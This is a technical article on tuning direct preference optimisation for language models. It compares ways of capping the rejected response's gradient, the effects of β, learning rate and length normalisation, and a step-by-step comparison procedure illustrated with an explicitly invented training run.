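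The original objective also limits how far a response's probability should fall. Under both KL and χPO, its best policy makes a response less likely by a factor of at most about exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1, this factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 but only 7 at β = 0.5, so a high β can leave a harmful answer too likely even without a cap. DPO can lower the probability further than this in practice, because its loss on a pair with a single label has no finite optimum.

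Sampling new answers from the current model makes it easier to suppress a behaviour without pushing its probability down indefinitely. If the model still complies with one in 1,000 harmful requests, eight samples for each of 7,500 harmful prompts would contain about 60 harmful answers, in the model's current wording. Training can then make those answers less likely. If the model complied only once in a million attempts, the same sampling would usually find no harmful answers, and training would stop for lack of examples even though some risk remained.

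## Choosing a remedy, setting its strength and checking the model

Capping the rejected term is one of several ways to stop training from lowering the chosen response's probability. Two older methods leave the rejected term unchanged and act directly to keep that probability from falling, while a higher β or a shorter run limits how far both responses' probabilities move. These remedies take less work than a new loss, so a cap should work better than they do to justify its use.

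### Protecting the chosen response

DPO+NLL adds supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response to DPO's loss (NLL stands for negative log-likelihood):

L = −log σ(m) − α log π(y_w | x), with chosen weight β σ(−m) + α and rejected weight β σ(−m)

Cho and colleagues point out that at the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added weight is at least ten times DPO's, because DPO's weight, β σ(−m), can't exceed β. The ratio is 20 at the first update and grows as DPO's weight shrinks. They also plotted the loss as a contour map for the earlier example, with a chosen probability of 0.4 and a rejected probability of 0.1. The map looked like DPO's at α = 0.01 and 0.1. At α = 1 the loss favoured a higher chosen probability, and at α = 10 it pulled the model far from the reference.

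The tenfold figure assumes that the program sums the NLL over the response's tokens. Many programs average it instead, which divides the added weight by the response's length. With 200 tokens and α = 1, the added weight is 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. Anyone copying a published α therefore has to know whether it was used with the sum or the average.

In the earlier example of overlapping gradients, the first update raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's only if the added weight is between 0.0125 and 0.04. With an added weight of 1, both responses gain probability, and the rejected one gains more. The added weight stays constant while DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, so with an added weight of 0.025, the rejected response starts to gain probability once the margin reaches about 0.8.

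DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. With the penalty constant of 5 that Cho and colleagues took from the original paper, the margin is

m = β · ( log r_w − log r − 5 · max(0, −log r_w) )

where r_w and r are again the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities relative to the reference model. Above the reference probability this is plain DPO. Below it, the chosen weight is six times the rejected weight. In the example with overlapping gradients, the chosen response would therefore hover around its reference probability while the rejected one kept falling. Cho and colleagues saw something similar on one of the four prompts in their toy task, where DPOP left the chosen response almost exactly at its reference probability.

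Cho and colleagues object that DPOP's derivative with respect to the rejected probability is still unbounded. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters does not diverge in the same way, but a related objection holds. DPOP doesn't limit how far the rejected response's probability can fall, and a large enough fall can still offset a drop in the chosen response's probability. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1, the DPOP loss is below its starting value once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by more than 6. Under DPO, a fall of more than 1 is enough.

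Benchmarks don't show clearly whether these methods or a cap work better. On the strictest IFEval measure, Cho and colleagues' 7B model solved 376 of 541 prompts with BDPO and 369 with DPO+NLL. They kept β at 0.1 for every method, so their results don't show whether DPO with a higher β would have done as well.

### Restraining both responses

Raising β makes DPO's weight fade sooner. If the chosen response's probability doesn't change, the coefficient is

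β σ(−m) = β · r^β / (1 + r^β)

At β = 1 the fraction is r/(1 + r), the same as BDPO's gate at λ = 0.5. DPO with β = 1 therefore stops pushing down a rejected response about as early as BDPO does, but its weight on the chosen response also shrinks, while BDPO's hardly changes. A cap is worth having if the model can still learn from the chosen response after the rejected one's probability has fallen. Otherwise, a higher β is simpler.

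Kruzhilov measured what β does when the learning rate is fixed. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The gap below is the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one, averaged over validation pairs:

| β | KL from the reference, per token | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
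| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |

From 0.0025 upwards, a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference, as the theory behind DPO suggests. Below that, the trend reverses. β also multiplies the gradient, so a very small β makes every update tiny and the model barely moves. Kruzhilov models this by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops when β σ(−m) drops below some tolerance τ. The gap at that point is

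(1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is below the tolerance from the first update. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ. The formula reproduces the shape of the measured curve, although Kruzhilov had to rescale the formula's output to fit the averages.

Stopping training earlier is the easiest remedy. In experiments by Pipano and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, DPO at its better β matched the more conservative losses after one epoch and fell behind only later.

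Sampling fresh rejected responses from the current model reduces squeezing, but it doesn't prevent the harm from pairs whose responses are too similar, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. Filtering out those pairs is the better remedy for that harm.

### What recent recipes use

Open training recipes mostly rely on these simpler remedies. DPO+NLL dates from 2024, and Cho and colleagues credit it partly to the technical report on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a recipe that still uses it, with α = 0.2, and calls the NLL term crucial for performance. That weight would be four times DPO's initial weight if the code sums the NLL term over tokens, but only 2% of it if the code averages the term over a 200-token response.

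In the same recipe, the TeleChat team follows Llama 3, also from 2024, by removing the termination token from the loss for both the chosen and rejected responses. Every response ends with this token, so training would otherwise raise its probability in the chosen response and lower it in the rejected one. Removing it slightly reduces the overlap that causes gradient entanglement.

The Olmo models instead use length-normalised DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the length of its response, according to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026). *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) uses the same normalisation, citing earlier work that found it generally better. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) also uses it. *WildTrace* (2026) reports an outside team's run on Olmo 3 7B and its public preference data, with a β that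 suggests length normalisation as well.

| Model or study | Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2.5 | DPO+NLL, α = 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Delta learning | Length-normalised DPO | swept | swept | 1 |
| Precise information control | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, outside run | DPO | 5 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

All four train for a single epoch, and none puts a floor or a gate on the rejected response. Among the released models covered here, SmolLM3 comes closest to using a cap, through APO. The wide use of the simpler remedies doesn't show that they are better, since most capped losses are recent and have had few independent tests.

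The available software also affects what people use. TRL, a widely used open-source training library, offers more than a dozen losses for preference pairs. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for this part of the library, lists several that limit the rejected response in some way:

| Option in TRL | Effect on the rejected response |
|---|---|
| `hinge` | Push stops when the gap between the log-ratios reaches 1/β |
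| `ipo` | Push shrinks to zero at a target gap and then reverses |
| `apo_zero` | Weight fades as the response's own log-ratio falls |
| `bco_pair` | Weight fades as a classifier becomes sure that the response is bad |
| `sppo_hard` | Pulls the log-ratio towards −1/(2β), from above or below |

BDPO, DPOP and Gate-DPO were not on the list in August 2026, but adding BDPO requires changing only one line of the loss. DPO+NLL needs no new code, because the trainer can add up several losses with chosen weights. One documented recipe combines the DPO, `bco_pair` and supervised fine-tuning losses with weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.

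The trainer logs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Its documented metrics don't include the KL divergence from the reference model or the log-probabilities of the top output and unrelated text, so measuring these requires separate code.

### How β and the learning rate change a cap's strength

The same cap can have a large effect at one β and almost none at another, so a sweep over β with a fixed λ also changes how much the cap adds. If only the rejected response moves, DPO's weight halves after that response's log-probability falls by 1.1/β. BDPO with λ = 0.5 halves the rejected weight after a fall of about 1.1, whatever the length of the response. The cap therefore acts ten times sooner than DPO's own weighting at β = 0.1, a hundred times sooner at β = 0.01, and at about the same point at β = 1.

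In DPO+NLL, the ratio of α to β determines how large the NLL term's weight is relative to DPO's initial weight. With α = 1 and the NLL summed over tokens, it is 20 times as large at β = 0.1 and 200 times as large at β = 0.01. Keeping α/β constant during a sweep over β prevents this relative weight from changing along with β.

AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has little effect on the updates. According to Kruzhilov, this hides β's effect on the step size across the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. β then mainly determines when a pair's weight fades. A cap still has an effect under AdamW, because it reduces the weight on the rejected example but not on the chosen one.

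Capping the rejected loss can make AdamW take larger steps on the chosen response. When the rejected part of the gradient disappears, the total gradient may shrink, and AdamW then scales up what remains. The best learning rate without a cap may therefore be too high with one. A high learning rate also weakens a hard clip, since a single update can carry a response far past the threshold before the clip takes effect. These points follow from the formulas, and I know of no experiment that isolates these effects.

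### Response length

A cap on the probability of a whole response acts sooner on long responses because small changes per token multiply. Length normalisation removes this dependence. Its margin is

m = β · ( log r_w / T_w − log r / T_l )

where T_w and T_l are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The next table gives the fall in each token's probability that halves the rejected weight when the chosen response doesn't change:

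| Length in tokens | BDPO, λ = 0.5, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 99.998% | 20% |
| 20 | 5% | 42% | 20% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 20% |

For responses longer than about 50 tokens, normalised DPO with β = 5 is more permissive than ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. At 200 tokens, it behaves like ordinary DPO with β = 0.025. A rejected response of that length can lose 44 in log-probability before its weight halves, compared with 11 under ordinary DPO with β = 0.1.

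Length normalisation also changes the balance between the two responses. The chosen weight becomes β σ(−m)/T_w and the rejected weight β σ(−m)/T_l, so their ratio is

k = T_w / T_l

A rejected response twice as long as the chosen one gets half its weight. Length normalisation therefore mildly caps the rejected response's weight in the pairs where Razin and colleagues expect the most displacement. If the rejected response is shorter, it gets more weight than the chosen one, and the risk of displacement grows.

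Combining normalisation with BDPO takes some care. Dividing the rejected log-ratio by the length before computing the floor makes the gate depend on the average token instead of the whole response. With λ = 0.5, the gate then halves only after each token has lost two thirds of its probability, which for 200 tokens is a fall of 220 in log-probability. The cap would hardly act at all. A clip that uses

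max( log r / T_l, −c )

in place of the normalised log-ratio is easier to set. With c = 0.05, a response of any length stops contributing after its tokens have lost about 5% of their probability on average. Mouiche and Bahi's sequence gate is also independent of length, since it uses the average token probability.

### Tuning and comparing

The choice of learning rate and β can matter more than the choice of loss, so beating a badly tuned DPO run is weak evidence that a capped loss is better. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using plain DPO with many combinations of learning rate and β. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model would win about 84% of direct comparisons. The whole gain from DPO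 over supervised fine-tuning was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO.

The best settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets, and very small models were especially unreliable for choosing settings. Two judge models ranked the settings almost identically for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, with correlations of at least 0.90, but disagreed at 0.6 billion parameters, where the correlation was −0.27.

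Validation loss was also a poor guide. On a scale where 0 is the best setting tested and 1 the worst, picking the run with the lowest validation loss gave an average of 0.53 over all benchmarks. Kruzhilov's experiments suggest this is partly because DPO's loss depends only on the product of β and the gap, so a small β with a large gap gives the same loss as a large β with a small gap. He compared a run at β = 0.01 with one at β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses differed by at most 0.005 after the first epoch, yet one model's KL divergence was three to four times the other's, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points. In another such comparison, the divergence differed tenfold. Dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant makes runs easier to compare without moving the optimum. Losses with different caps aren't comparable either, since a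 floor changes the lowest value the loss can reach.

A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. **Tune DPO without a cap.** Try three learning rates and three values of β for one epoch, and save checkpoints along the way. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings after 20 to 30% of a run were already informative, so poor settings can stop there. If the diagnosis points to similar pairs or wrong labels, fix the data before going further.

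2. **Run the cap once at its published default.** This means λ = 0.5 for BDPO and a threshold of 0.10 for Gate-DPO's sequence version. Keep β and the learning rate from the best uncapped run. For a clip with no default, find the point in that run where the chosen response began to fall, and set the floor near the rejected log-ratio at that point.

3. **Try a few strengths.** Two weaker and two stronger settings are usually enough to show a trend, each with at least two learning rates. BDPO's λ is a poor knob for long responses, because the middle of its range gives nearly the same cap. Don't choose by the chosen response's probability, which can keep improving as the cap gets too strong.

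4. **Repeat the finalists with several seeds.** If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of three seeds has a standard error of 0.8 points. Eight seeds bring it down to 0.5. The uncapped baseline needs as many seeds and as much tuning as the capped run.

5. **Compare at equal KL.** Sample answers from each checkpoint, average log(π/π_ref) over them, and plot each score against this estimate. A capped run usually stays closer to the reference, and an earlier checkpoint of the uncapped run would have been closer too. The cap has helped only if it scores higher at the same divergence. An average can hide large drift on a few prompts, so it is worth checking the KL for groups of prompts as well.

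6. **Test what the model writes.** The test should match the intended use. On the 4-billion-parameter model, Mahadik and colleagues found that chat benchmarks favoured a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, while fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following favoured one five times as high. None of their eleven benchmarks measures refusals or diversity, so these need tests of their own.

A test of refusals should sample many answers to harmful requests and include similar harmless requests to catch a model that refuses too much. Detecting rare failures takes large samples, because even if 1,000 answers contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. For diversity, pass@k on problems with checkable answers shows whether the model has lost alternative solutions. Where answers can't be checked, several samples per prompt will show whether the model keeps giving the same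 one.

### An invented run

The following invented numbers show how a cap's strength appears in the logs. Suppose a team trains a chat model for one epoch at β = 0.1 on responses of about 200 tokens. The team uses a hard clip, so a rejected response stops contributing to the gradient when its log-ratio falls below a floor. The first four rows are average changes in log-probability on held-out pairs.

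| Measure | Start | No cap | Floor at −60 (too weak) | Floor at −15 (suitable) | Floor at −1 (too strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0 | −14 | −13 | +3 | +5 |
| Rejected response | 0 | −38 | −36 | −16 | −1 |
| Top output | 0 | +22 | +21 | +6 | +3 |
| Unrelated text | 0 | −30 | −28 | −5 | −2 |
| Training pairs past the floor at the end | – | – | 4% | 55% | 80% |
| KL per token | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
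| Win rate against the starting model | 50% | 54% | 54% | 60% | 53% |
| Harmful requests answered | 4% | 6% | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Problems solved in at least one of 8 attempts | 70% | 63% | 64% | 71% | 66% |

With the floor at −60, few rejected responses reach it, and every figure is close to the uncapped run's. You could not detect the problem from the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which is 23, compared with 19 for the suitable cap.

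The floor at −1 is harder to recognise as a mistake because it gives the highest chosen probability and the lowest KL. But the probability of the rejected response has barely changed, and in 80% of the pairs that response no longer affects training, so the model is mostly learning to imitate the chosen responses. It answers as many harmful requests as before and solves fewer problems when given eight attempts at each.

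The floor at −15 gives the best scores, with a win rate 6 points above the uncapped run's. But the uncapped run has drifted more than twice as far from the reference. Suppose its checkpoint at a KL of 0.08 had a win rate of 57%. The capped run would then lead by 3 points. If each win rate comes from 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is also about 3 points, so the team can't yet tell whether the cap helped. It should run more seeds and score more prompts. If the lead disappears and the earlier checkpoint does equally well on refusals and problem-solving, stopping the uncapped run early is the better choice.
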